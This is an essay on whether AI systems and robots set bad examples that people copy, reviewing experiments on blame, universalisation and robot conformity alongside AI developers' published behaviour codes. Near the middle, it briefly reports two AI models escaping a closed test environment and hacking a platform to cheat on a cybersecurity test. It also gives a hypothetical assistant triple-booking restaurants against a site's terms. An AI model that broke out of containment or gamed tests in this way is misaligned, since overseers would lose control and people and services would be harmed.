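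Evaluators also divided responsibility between the person who chose and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all with the person who chose) to 100 (all with the adviser). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 36 for an AI adviser and 38 for a human one. Leib and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and note that the scale may have encouraged people to see responsibility as a "fixed pie", in which one party's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. Evaluators could not punish the adviser.

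Experiments in which people rate each party separately suggest that responsibility is not a fixed total divided among the parties. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people stories about a driver with an AI warning system. When the story ended in a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale if the AI had been active than if it had been switched off. They rated the AI 47 points more responsible, though still well below the driver. With 194 other people and a warning system that did not use AI, the researchers found no reliable shift in either rating. Participants described both systems as tools but still held the AI partly responsible.

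Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, found a similar pattern among 300 young adults. As the AI contributed more to a flawed legal recommendation, the human reviewer's responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The stories with more AI involvement also gave the reviewer less authority and fewer chances to intervene, so the drop may simply reflect what participants read about the reviewer's role.

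These three experiments provide little evidence about designers because none of them included questions about the company behind the AI. *Don't blame me* (2026) included such questions in a study where 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. It examined the effect of a support system that restricted which interventions they could choose. Participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible across the conditions.

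All four experiments also concern advice or assistance, and nobody in them copied a machine. A driver who offers the excuse that a driverless car did the same thing might get no leniency. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) is the nearest parallel, but it examines chains of spreading human actions. It concludes that blame follows the causal chain.

An advised person deserves more leniency if she never really made up her own mind. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed a chatbot's moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a moral adviser. The researchers suspect that advice offers "a cheap way to escape from a moral dilemma", and following it for that reason is hardly a deliberate choice.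 But Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that a live chat with an AI had no detectable effect on how much people gave to charity.

### Whether the designer can share the blame

Critics of the intervening-choice principle reply that two people can be responsible for the same harm, so the driver's fault need not cancel the designer's. The principle grew out of the idea that one person's voluntary act cannot also be somebody else's doing. Feinberg rejected this idea and saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. Courts also hold two people responsible for one death. When a doctor's negligent treatment kills the victim of an attack, the attacker can still be guilty of causing the death, and the doctor may be liable too.

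However, the attacker had already done something wrong before the doctor arrived. The car rolled through the junction safely, and critics object only because a driver copied it. They have to show that setting a bad example was a fault before they can say the designer shares the driver's fault.

The British Supreme Court's decision in *Hughes* supports this answer. An unlicensed, uninsured man was driving carefully when a driver high on heroin swerved into him and died. The court held that the unlicensed man had not caused the death, because there was no fault in his driving. *Novus Actus and Beyond* draws from the case the principle that people are responsible only for the kinds of risk that the rule they broke is meant to prevent. A stop line is meant to prevent collisions with the car that crosses it, and keeping other drivers in good habits is at best a side benefit.

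The critics' best response is that the cyclist made no choice, unlike the person who died in *Kennedy*. Blaming the driver also doesn't explain why a designer who foresaw such injuries didn't add three seconds to each stop, which would have prevented some of them. The intervening-choice principle helps courts decide whom to punish or make pay after a harm. Even there, Summers reads Hart and Honoré as explaining how judges reason, without showing that their reasoning is good. A designer still deciding how the car should behave can agree that a driver who copied it would deserve all the legal blame and still have a reason to make the car stop. That reason is weaker for a robot that only adults follow across the road, because they mostly put themselves at risk.

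## The view that the general policy should be judged

A designer who decides how the car should behave at an empty junction is deciding for 10,000 cars at every empty junction they reach, because the whole fleet runs the same software. On a third view, we should judge that general policy, which can be bad even if no human ever copies it.

The view starts from the fact that copies of one program act the same way, or nearly so, in the same situation. If low evening sun hides cyclists from one car's cameras, it hides them from every car in the fleet. Human drivers decide separately whether to stop, and they make different mistakes.

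Suppose each roll through a stop line has a one in 10 million chance of injuring somebody the sensors missed. Most people would ignore a risk that small for a single roll. But the fleet in the earlier example rolls through 73 million stop lines a year, so its cars would injure about seven people a year even if no one copied them.

### What if everyone did that?

Philosophers call the general form of this test universalisation, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone in the same position acted the same way.

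Immanuel Kant gave the most famous version in 1785, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. He argued that people should act only on principles they could also will to be universal laws. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the man could not get his loan. Kant's objection does not depend on anyone copying the man, who does wrong even if nobody finds out.

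Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results for everyone if people generally accepted them, and they condemn acts that those rules forbid. This version and Kant's can disagree about the opening cases. If all guests praised all dinners, the cook would learn nothing from praise and would stop enjoying it, so the white lie looks bad on Kant's test. Rolling through empty junctions passes his test more easily, because each driver would still save three seconds if everyone did it. But a rule consequentialist would also count the people those drivers would hit.

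The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* compares the question to working out what all of us could agree to, which connects it to a third tradition, contractualism. Cyclists might well reject a general permission to roll, however much time it would save in total.

### How ordinary people use the test

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether people without philosophical training reason this way. They used "threshold problems", in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do.

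In their main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook goes on sale. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. One of them, John, wants to use the hook. In one version, none of the others is interested. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. Either way, John knows that he will be the only user, and no rule forbids the hook.

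John's act has the same effects in both versions, but 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested in the hook and only 44 per cent when everybody was. Fear of imitation cannot easily explain the gap, because the researchers excluded participants who did not accept that the others would leave the hook alone.

Participants may simply have taken the nineteen refusals as a sign of a norm against the hook. A further experiment controlled for this by keeping the refusals the same and varying the lake. The other holidaymakers were now all committed to traditional fishing. When widespread use of the hook would destroy the fish, 51 per cent of participants accepted John's using it, compared with 93 per cent when no number of users could do any damage.

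Levine and colleagues put the reasoning into a formula for the probability that someone will call an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

U(0) is how well things go for everyone if nobody does the act, and U(n) is how well they go if all n people who want to do it do so. The number τ sets how strongly the difference matters, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. If U(n) is far below U(0), the probability falls towards zero. Someone who judged John purely by results would instead compare the lake as it is with the lake after one more person uses the hook, and would give the same answer however many others were interested.

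The formula counts people who would *like* to act because asking "what if everyone did that?" literally gives absurd results. For example, society would collapse if everyone became a dentist. The researchers therefore ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to become a dentist, and the answer is that most people still wouldn't want to.

They also compared Kant's version with the version that counts everyone's welfare. In a new story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if all the fishermen used it too. His own business would not suffer if they did, so his principle does not defeat its purpose. Still, 42 per cent of participants found his act acceptable when the fishermen were interested in using the oil, compared with 71 per cent when they were not, so participants seemed to care about everyone who used the lake.

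Not everyone reasons like this. When 350 people judged John's act with six different numbers of interested neighbours, 55 per cent approved every time and 18 per cent disapproved every time. Only 27 per cent changed their answers, and their approval fell mostly when the number of interested neighbours passed the point at which the fish would suffer. These percentages exclude another 350 people who failed questions that checked their understanding, so they apply to unusually careful readers.

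Children gave weaker evidence of the same pattern. The researchers told 191 children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. They described him as completely alone, so that the children would not think he was setting an example. The children were more likely to say he could take the stone when no other child wanted one than when others did. But most of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to both.

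These results show that a minority of people do reason by universalisation, at least in stories designed to elicit it. They don't show that this reasoning is right, and the stories were about people, not machines.

### When "everyone" is a fleet

John could truthfully say that nobody else was going to use the hook, but the car's designer can't say that no other car will make the rolling stop, because the other 9,999 run the same software. For her, "what if everyone did that?" is partly a question about what will happen, so she has to judge the whole policy even if she rejects Kant and cares only about actual results.

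The policy view can object to some acts that nobody sees. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a restaurant table on Friday. The assistant books tables at three restaurants, against the booking site's terms, and cancels two of them an hour beforehand. If one assistant does this, people without a booking take the spare tables and nobody loses anything. If 5,000 copies do it in one city on one evening, restaurants are left half empty and start to demand deposits from everyone. Users see only the table they got, so they don't learn to imitate the triple booking. Each triple booking looks harmless if judged by its own effects, but the policy is plainly bad.

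The same reasoning counts against programming cars to come to a full stop only when a human driver is watching, because even a small risk to people on deserted side roads adds up across a fleet.

The verdicts reverse when a machine does something safely and people copy it badly. If the fleet's sensors were so good that its rolls never hurt anyone, every car with such sensors could roll through every empty junction, so the policy would pass. But human drivers who copy the car can't see past a hedge, so someone who judges the car by what people learn from it will want it to stop at the junction.

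A rule consequentialist can avoid this disagreement by counting imitation among the policy's results, but she then needs the same evidence about imitation as everyone else. A Kantian has less reason to count it, because the Kantian test concerns those in the car's position, and a driver without the car's sensors is not in that position.

### What developers publish

Developers of AI models already write general policies for every copy of a model. Anthropic describes the constitution for its model Claude as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and wants all other training and instructions to fit its letter and spirit. The company argues that publishing the constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, and that this will matter more as AI gains influence in society.

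If the policy is public, an onlooker who looks it up may learn that a deviation was a fault and ignore it. Or she may learn that the company intended it, which makes it look authorised and perhaps more worth copying.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says a clear public framework is needed because AI is increasingly capable and widely used. One of the main parts of the Spec is a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by source. The blogger thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version ranked the platform first, then the developer who builds on it, then the user. All the other rules were subject to this ranking, so whoever controlled the platform level could change them. Under such a scheme, a user cannot get an exception to a platform rule simply by ordering one.

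Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft intends it to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* that the draft includes a chain of command. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning.

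*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes the clause most relevant to small deviations, which requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A delivery robot built on that principle would wait at a jammed crossing signal and report that it could not deliver.

Failing looks wasteful in that case, but a willingness to break rules rather than fail can do far more damage elsewhere. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) describes how, that July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the code-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A developer has to choose one disposition for all copies of a model in all their tasks, and may reasonably accept many undelivered parcels to avoid one such break-in. This argument for strictness applies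 even if nobody imitates the models.

### Policies with exceptions

Judging the general policy does not by itself favour strict compliance, because a policy can include exceptions. "Roll through if the side road is clear" is as general as "always stop", and every car in the fleet can follow it. "Cross a stop line on red to let an ambulance through" is a better policy than never crossing one.

The difficulty is deciding how narrow an exception may be. Levine and colleagues point out that if John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle behind his act could be that everybody may use it, that everybody may use it on 17 July, or that everybody named John may. Almost any act passes if the principle is described narrowly enough. An earlier abstract by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, *What if everybody did that?*, applied the test to all people who are "similarly situated", which suggests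 a limit. John's name can't justify an exception because it has no effect on the fish, but a car's sensors might, because they affect the risk at a junction.

With machines, the exception also has to work in practice. The car rolls when its software classifies the side road as clear, even if the road isn't. If the software is wrong once in a million times, the fleet rolls out in front of somebody 73 times a year, and if one in ten of those mistakes causes an injury, that makes the seven injuries a year from the start of this section. A designer who tests the policy only as it would work with perfect software will miss all of them.

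An assistant usually can't check what users tell it, so a policy of helping people deceive a dying mother about an unhappy marriage is really a policy of helping everyone who claims to have a dying mother, including some who are lying. The policy may still be a good one, since most people who write such a message are probably telling the truth and a liar gains little. But it would be indefensible if the same story could persuade the assistant to help someone empty the mother's bank account.

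The policy view supports exceptions when copies can recognise them reliably or when mistakes do little harm. It supports strict rules when a mistake would be serious and every copy would make it.

### The factual questions that divide the three views

The triple booking is a bad policy whether or not anyone copies it. When people can see a deviation, much of the disagreement about it depends on facts about imitation. Someone who thinks nobody else is responsible for what an adult freely chooses to copy can set aside most of these facts, but not those about children. Everyone else needs answers to four questions.

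1. **Who copies machines?** If only young children do, judging the robot by what it teaches and judging it by its own effects lead to much the same policy. The two views come apart if adults copy as well.
2. **Do people copy rule-breaking?** Someone might copy the way a robot opens a box and still refuse to follow it across on red. Jackson and Williams's ratings don't settle this.
3. **Does the copying last?** In the invented fleet example, a lasting habit caused a hundred times as many injuries as a single copied stop. It also matters whether there is carry-over, meaning that people use behaviour picked up from a machine with other people or in other settings.
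4. **Does it spread further?** Onward copying happens when people copy the first human imitator without ever having seen the machine. If every two people who copied led one more to do so, the total would eventually double. A software update that made every car stop would not reach those drivers.

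## Whether children and adults copy robots

In the earlier example, a woman and a seven-year-old boy each followed a delivery robot into the road. Experiments suggest that a child is more likely than an adult to do this, although adults also follow robots when they can't tell what the right answer is. In most of these experiments, people watch a robot judge the length of a line, open a box or mime a gesture, then do the task themselves. The results are therefore mostly about whether people copy a robot's answers, words and movements, rather than whether they break rules after seeing a robot do so.

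### Asch's experiment with robots

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated Asch's line task with three robots as the accomplices. The robots were Naos, humanoids 58 centimetres tall, each with its own voice and eye colour. The participant always answered after them. As in Asch's version, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. After answering, a robot sometimes turned and looked at the participant for a second and a half, which the researchers intended as mild social pressure.

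Sixty adults took part, 20 alone, 20 with three human accomplices and 20 with the robots. The human accomplices made people much less accurate on the 12 misleading rounds, and 83 per cent of the wrong answers in that group matched the accomplices' answers. The robots had no detectable effect on adults. This counts against the strongest form of the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which holds that everyone responds to machines socially and automatically.

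Children went along with the robots. Researchers tested 43 pupils aged 7 to 9 at their school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots, and told them it was an eye test. According to the University of Plymouth, children who worked alone scored 87 per cent and children who sat with the robots scored 75 per cent. When the robots answered wrongly and a child did too, the child's answer matched theirs 74 per cent of the time. Each round had two wrong lines to choose from, so random mistakes would have matched the robots' answer about half the time.

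The children's accuracy did not drop on the six rounds where the robots answered correctly, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. If the two scores are for the misleading rounds, the average child made about three mistakes in twelve with the robots and one and a half without them. Most of the children's answers were right even when three robots had just given a wrong one.

Vollmer and colleagues consider the right answer obvious, so they interpret the drop as normative conformity, meaning that the children wanted to fit in. But the answer was less obvious to these children than to Asch's students. People judging Asch's lines alone made almost no mistakes, whereas the children got 13 per cent wrong when alone. A child who isn't sure which line matches may take three robots' confident answers as evidence, which would be informational conformity. Comparing public with private answers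 could have helped separate the two motives, but all the children answered aloud.

Children may also have been deferring to the adult who ran the test and treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that robots outside the laboratory also belong to people or organisations and may pass on their owners' pressure. A child at the kerb could similarly assume that an adult has decided the delivery robot may cross.

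No child did the task with human accomplices, because it is hard to find children who can play that part convincingly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether children follow robots more or less readily than they follow each other. The contrast between children and adults is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. It rests on groups of about 20, and the researchers analysed the two age groups separately instead of testing the difference between them. Nobody aged 10 to 17 took part, so the experiment doesn't show when the influence fades.

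### When adults follow robots

Vollmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and others in which adults also did not conform to robots. The adults followed human accomplices but not four Nao robots, whether the lines they were comparing were easy or hard to tell apart.

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that adults had resisted copying the robots because they could see the right answer for themselves. They therefore chose a task with no obvious right answer, based on the card game Dixit. A player sees six whimsical drawings and picks the one that best represents a word, such as "irony". Thirty adults each played 20 rounds with three snowman-shaped robots 15 centimetres tall.

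After picking a card, all participants could change their choice, but only half first saw how many players had picked each card. In six rounds, the researchers programmed all three robots to pick the same plausible card, which differed from the participant's. Participants who saw the counts changed their answer to match the robots' in 29 per cent of these rounds. Those who didn't see the counts changed theirs in 6 per cent.

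Participants were less likely to follow the robots again after the robots had been wrong. Those who switched to the robots' card and were right switched again in 55 per cent of the next such rounds, compared with 29 per cent for those who switched and were wrong. More than half of those who were wrong never switched again. These percentages come from only about 26 switches, but they fit what participants said afterwards. One had expected robots to be good at the game and later disregarded them completely.

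Most of this copying looks like informational conformity. When the researchers asked participants who had seen the robots' picks why they changed their answers, 69 per cent said that the robots seemed cleverer or that a group is usually right. Nobody mentioned peer pressure. For the word "control", every participant picked a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and none switched to the robots' choice.

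A larger experiment with the same kind of game suggests that pressure also plays some part. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, had 63 people play with three robots and varied what they knew about the robots' answers. People conformed more when they knew they were in the minority, and those who reported feeling more pressure conformed more often. The researchers conclude that robots cause both informational and social conformity. But learning that three players disagree with you is also evidence that you are wrong, so the effect of being in a minority could be partly informational. The link between reported pressure and conformity is stronger evidence for a social motive, though it relies on self-reports.

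Uncertainty explains much of the difference between these results and Vollmer's, but probably not all of it. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment by Elson and others in which 119 people aged 19 to 24 did Asch's line task in a simulated video call with seven Nao robots. About 48 per cent conformed, compared with roughly three quarters of Asch's students. Conformity was highest early on and fell sharply in the second half of the session.

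The larger number of robots probably does not explain the disagreement, since Asch found that accomplices beyond the third added little to conformity. The studies may disagree partly because they measured conformity differently. Vollmer and colleagues compared average accuracy, which makes conformity look less common than counting the people who yield does, because many people may yield only once or twice.

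In public, a robot is more likely to be among people than to outnumber them. In *Adults still can't resist*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore tested adults in groups that included a single robot, again with Asch's task. The adults conformed to these groups. It is hard to say how much the robot contributed, since people also conform to majorities made up only of humans.

The experiment is more informative about a robot that disagrees with everyone else. When the robot gave the correct answer and the rest of the group a wrong one, participants conformed less and became more accurate. A human dissenter had a similar but somewhat stronger effect. When the robot gave a different wrong answer, participants again conformed less but were no more accurate. Asch's task has only three lines to choose from, so some who abandoned the majority's answer probably gave the robot's instead.

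Qin and colleagues' results suggest that a delivery robot crossing on red past a waiting crowd could make impatient pedestrians feel free to cross, as they already wanted to, and that a few people may also copy an error they would not have made alone. However, judging lines on a screen carries no physical risk, so people may be more careful at a kerb.

Reviewing earlier research, Zonca and colleagues report that people tend to comply with robots more on practical tasks than on social judgments, and typically only when they are unsure what to do. Adults who see a robot cross the road where a parked lorry blocks the view may therefore believe that nothing is coming, without changing their minds about obeying red lights.

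Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers found that people conformed significantly more often to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text. If the same is true of moral advice, a spoken suggestion to praise the bad dinner would influence more people than a typed one.

### Children who copy pointless steps

If an adult taps a box before lifting its lid, a five-year-old will often tap it too, even when the tapping clearly does nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation. Children may wrongly believe that the extra step helps, or they may want to bond with the person who showed them. They may also think the step is part of the proper way to open the box, in which case overimitation would be close to learning a rule.

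In *Preschoolers' Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots*, Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues tried to separate these motives in a study of 107 children aged 5 to 6. Twenty-nine watched videos of a woman taking a golden marble out of a transparent box, and 34 watched a Nao robot do the same. The other 44 received the box without a demonstration. Children could exchange each marble for a sticker.

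In the first video, the woman or robot greeted the child, pushed a lever from side to side, pressed a button, opened a flap and pulled out a marble with a magnetic rod. Only the flap and the rod were necessary, and the child could see through the box that the lever and button did nothing to the marbles. The experimenter told the child to get a marble however they liked and left the room. In the second video, the same woman or robot went straight to the flap, and in the third used the lever and button first again. The child had a turn alone after each video.

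The table gives the share of children who used the lever, the button or both. Among those who saw no demonstration, 27 per cent did, presumably out of curiosity.

| What the child had just seen | Watched the woman (29 children) | Watched the robot (34 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Lever and button, then flap | 83% | 91% |
| Flap only | 34% | 44% |
| Lever and button, then flap again | 79% | 91% |

The children copied the robot about as much as they copied the woman, and the small differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance. After the efficient demonstration, neither group used the lever and button reliably more than children who had seen no video.

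The third turn is the most revealing because the children had just seen that they could get a marble without the lever or button, and most had done it themselves. They probably no longer thought those steps were necessary. Some took the marble out directly, put it back, and then went through the pointless steps. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the children had a social motive. The children may have wanted to bond with the woman or robot, or been following a norm such as "I will do what you do".

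The study may still have missed a preference for copying people. The woman imitated the robot's stiff movements so that the videos would match, which may have made her a less natural model. Both models also appeared on a screen. Some children may have been trying to please the experimenter, who had played a game with them beforehand, although she turned her back during the videos and stayed outside during their turns. The robot's friendly behaviour may also have mattered. Some children waved back when it greeted them, and a third of those who watched it said it was alive. A delivery robot with wheels and no face might have less influence.

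Sommer, Davidson and colleagues (2020), in *Preschool children overimitate robots, but do so less than they overimitate humans*, found that preschool children copied pointless steps from a robot, but less than from a person, whether the steps looked ritualistic or functional. The researchers suggest that children start by copying everything, planning to work out later what matters, and copy more faithfully when they can relate to the demonstrator socially.

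Both studies found that young children copy robots, and they differ only on whether children copy people more. The shared finding matters more to a company that sends delivery robots past a nursery, because a robot could lead a child into the road even if children are more likely to copy a person.

In Schleihauf's study, the children followed whatever the robot had done most recently, so a robot that changes its behaviour may be able to undo its own bad example. If a company updated its delivery robots to wait at red lights, children who saw them waiting might start to wait too. But the whole session lasted about 17 minutes, and a habit practised for months may be harder to change.

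Nobody had told the children not to push the useless lever. The results suggest that children will treat a robot's way of doing something as the way to do it when they have no reason to object. A child whose parents have taught her to wait for the green light has such a reason. To find out whether a rule or a robot's example has more influence, researchers would have to tell children not to push the lever and then show them the robot pushing it.

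### Older children in groups

In *Who will you imitate?*, Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025) studied 72 children aged 9 to 14, in groups of four, at a school in Italy. A Nao robot standing on the teacher's desk led a game based on a popular dance song. It named an action, the children mimed it in their own way, and the robot then showed its version. Later, everybody performed the actions together to music.

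The robot steered an imaginary car and waved much as a child would. Two of its gestures were deliberately odd. To "fly", it tilted its outstretched arms like a gliding plane instead of flapping them. To cheer, it slowly raised one arm and said the Italian for "hurray" in a flat voice.

The children moved at least partly in the robot's way in 21.5 per cent of trials before they saw its versions of flying and cheering, and in 43.8 per cent during the music. The robot's example roughly doubled the odd gestures, but in most trials the children kept to the usual ones, even though the robot was explaining the rules and leading the game. They had been learning to program the Nao, so its novelty probably doesn't explain why they copied it.

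Afterwards, 70 per cent of the children said they had imitated the robot, and another 22 per cent said they sometimes had. Some may have been thinking of the ordinary gestures, which nearly everyone performed as the robot did. Pusceddu and colleagues suspect that others gave the answer they thought was right because they were at school. Either way, the children's answers alone would have been misleading about how often they copied the robot's odd behaviour.

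In ten of the eighteen groups, one child regularly started before the rest, and the others' gestures were strongly associated with that child's. When the first child copied the robot's odd gesture, the others did too in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent when the first child used the usual gesture. The others may have been following their classmate, or they may all have been used to making the same gesture. Pusceddu and colleagues consider the first explanation plausible, because the leading child moved first, but say they need more data.

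If the first explanation is right, a delivery robot's influence on a group of schoolchildren could depend heavily on whether the boldest child follows it. If one child steps off the kerb, friends who would otherwise have ignored the robot could step off too. This would not count as onward copying, because the friends also saw the robot.

A robot can also lose influence over children by giving a wrong answer, much as it did with the adults playing Dixit. In an earlier study by Pusceddu and colleagues, children and teenagers playing a strategy game rarely changed their plans on a robot's advice, especially after it had made mistakes. Onlookers who see a robot cross safely have no such reason to distrust it, even if it barely made it across.

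### The "bungo" study

So far, people had the chance to copy a robot only while they were doing the same task as the robot. If a child picks up a way of speaking from a machine, the more worrying possibility is that she will start to speak to people in that way. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested this kind of carry-over by inventing a word that no child could have learned elsewhere. They recruited 22 children aged 5 to 10, who went through five stages:

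1. An animated robot or cactus on a tablet chatted with the child. It explained that it sometimes spoke very slowly, and that the child could say "bungo" to speed it up. When it slowed down, 14 of the 22 children used the word immediately. The other eight needed between one and three reminders.
2. The child then talked to whichever of the two characters was new to her. This character also slowed down, but never mentioned the word. Seventeen of the 22 children (77 per cent) said "bungo" to it.
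3. The researcher left the room, and the child's parent, following instructions, occasionally slowed down while chatting. Nineteen children completed this stage, because three parents forgot to slow down or ran out of time. Thirteen of the 19 (68 per cent) said "bungo".
4. The researcher returned to interview the child about robots and asked three of the questions very slowly. Four of the 22 children (18 per cent) said "bungo".
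5. Within a day, parents tried speaking slowly again at home. By their own reports, 11 of 20 children (55 per cent) said "bungo".

A team member in another room controlled both characters and spoke their lines, which the app turned into a synthetic voice. The children were therefore talking to something more fluent than the voice assistants of 2021 and closer in fluency to today's chatbots.

Whether children carried the word over depended on whom they were talking to. Only two of the children who had said "bungo" to a parent also said it to the researcher a few minutes later, although she, like the parent, had watched them use it with the second character and would have understood it. Some children visibly noticed that she was speaking strangely. One boy put down his toy, stared at her, grinned at his mother and seemed to be holding back laughter, but he let the researcher finish.

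The children also used the word differently with their parents. They said it to the characters matter-of-factly, as if pressing a button. Of the 13 who said it to a parent, 11 said it playfully or affectionately, and several parents later called it an inside joke. Others objected to the parent's behaviour instead. One girl exclaimed that her mother was turning into the robots and asked the camera whether someone could help her. Children who find it funny or alarming when a parent talks like a machine clearly expect people and machines to talk differently.

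Saying "bungo" to an adult often means interrupting her and telling her to hurry up, which many people would consider rude. No other experiment described here tests copying that could break a small social rule. The characters had taught the children that interrupting was welcome, and many went on to interrupt their parents, but most let the researcher finish. In Bicchieri's terms, they seem to have formed an expectation about how to talk to these characters without applying it to adults in general. However, the characters taught the word through instruction, so the result provides little evidence about children who merely watch a machine break a rule.

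The fixed order of the stages may have exaggerated the difference between parents and the researcher, because every child met the slow-speaking researcher last and may have tired of the joke by then. The formality of an interview compared with a chat may also have contributed. No group of children learned the word from a person, so we don't know whether children would have said it to the researcher more often if they had learned it from a friend. The figures from home depend on parents who knew the purpose of the study and tested their children without supervision.

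Hiniker told the University of Washington that the study had made her more confident that children would tell devices and people apart. But she added that talking to machines might still subtly influence children's language or tone of voice with other people. The study used a nonsense word, which is easy to recognise as a machine's, and the children had known it for less than an hour. If a child spends a year giving a speaker orders without saying "please", she will have no such clue to where she learned the habit.

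## Whether people break a rule after seeing it broken

A pedestrian who follows a delivery robot across the road on red breaks a rule, unlike the children who pushed a robot's useless lever. Research going back seventy years shows that pedestrians follow other people across on red. It is less clear why they do, and whether they would also follow a robot depends largely on the reason.

### Following a person across on red

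Lefkowitz, Blake and Mouton (1955) sent a man to a crossing with an automatic signal and had him sometimes cross against it. Pedestrians broke the rule more often when he did so than when he obeyed the signal or was absent. They also broke it more often when his clothes suggested high status. *The Influence of Status on Pedestrians' Failure to Observe a Road-Safety Rule* (Gueguen and Pichot, 2001) describes the high-status outfit as a suit, tie and hat, and the other as dirty cotton trousers and a faded T-shirt.

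In *To Violate or Not to Violate*, Farrar (1984) observed 2,219 pedestrians and found that they were more likely to cross against the signal when someone else did. They were less likely to do so when a uniformed authority figure was present.

It is uncertain whether the rule-breaker's status affects imitation. *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022) cites a study by Dolphin and others in which neither status nor gender had an effect. Group size was a better predictor, and people imitated more in smaller groups. The disagreement matters for machines that seem to have official approval, such as a delivery robot in the city council's colours, which would be the equivalent of the man in the suit. If status has no effect, the colours may not make people more likely to copy the robot.

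People also follow strangers who aren't working for the researchers. *Pedestrians follow the herd instinct when crossing the road* (Edwards, 2010) describes a study by Jolyon Faria and others of 365 people at a busy crossing in Leeds. They were 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to cross once the person next to them had set off. Two people side by side might also set off one after the other because both saw the same gap in the traffic, so the researchers used computer simulations to see what would happen if pedestrians ignored each other. Men were more likely to follow than women.

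How readily people follow someone who breaks a rule seems to vary between countries. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) filmed three crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. People crossed on red in 41.9 per cent of 3,814 crossings in Strasbourg and 2.1 per cent of 1,631 in Nagoya. Among people who reached the kerb during a red light, 76.3 per cent in Strasbourg and 5.7 per cent in Nagoya crossed before it changed. When somebody crossed on red, people in Strasbourg were about twice as likely to follow as people in Nagoya. This last comparison probably rests on few Japanese cases, since only about 34 of the Nagoya crossings were on red.

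Pelé and colleagues also argue that people who wait make others less likely to cross on red. In their earlier study of people crossing alone, 67 per cent in France and 6.9 per cent in Japan crossed on red, compared with 41.9 and 2.1 per cent when others were around. However, the figures for people with others around include those who arrived on green and had no chance to break the rule. Without them, the figures are 76.3 and 5.7 per cent. If the earlier study also left such people out, these are the right figures to compare, and the French were more likely to cross on red with others around than alone.

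### Why a pedestrian might follow

A pedestrian who follows someone across the road against the signal may have changed her mind about the norm, concluding that people here ignore the signal or that nobody at this kerb will object if she does. She may instead take the other person's crossing as a cue that the road is clear, without changing her opinion of the rule. She may also feel safer crossing with someone else because she expects drivers to notice two people sooner than one.

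If a suit did attract followers, a changed norm would explain why, since wearing one doesn't help anyone see whether the road is clear. A changed norm also fits the contrast between the two cities. People in Nagoya set off in quick succession on green once the first person moved, which Pelé and colleagues interpret as strong conformity, but they were less willing than people in Strasbourg to follow someone on red. Someone stepping off the kerb is about equally good evidence of a clear road in either city, so that evidence alone can't explain the difference. Cédric Sueur, who led the research, says in *French pedestrians see green light, even when it's red* (2017) that people in Japan are more concerned about others' opinion, not more afraid of a ticket. But they may also be less willing to take risks.

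If people wait at red lights because they fear disapproval, reminding them that others are watching might make more of them wait. Jay, Lecouvreur and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Care About Social Control*, tested this on 2,967 pedestrians by hanging pictures of eyes next to the lights at three Strasbourg crossings. Neither a child's eyes nor an angry woman's significantly reduced crossing on red. A picture can't disapprove of anyone, so the experiment is a weak test of how real bystanders affect pedestrians. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a robot could make people wait just by pointing a camera at them.

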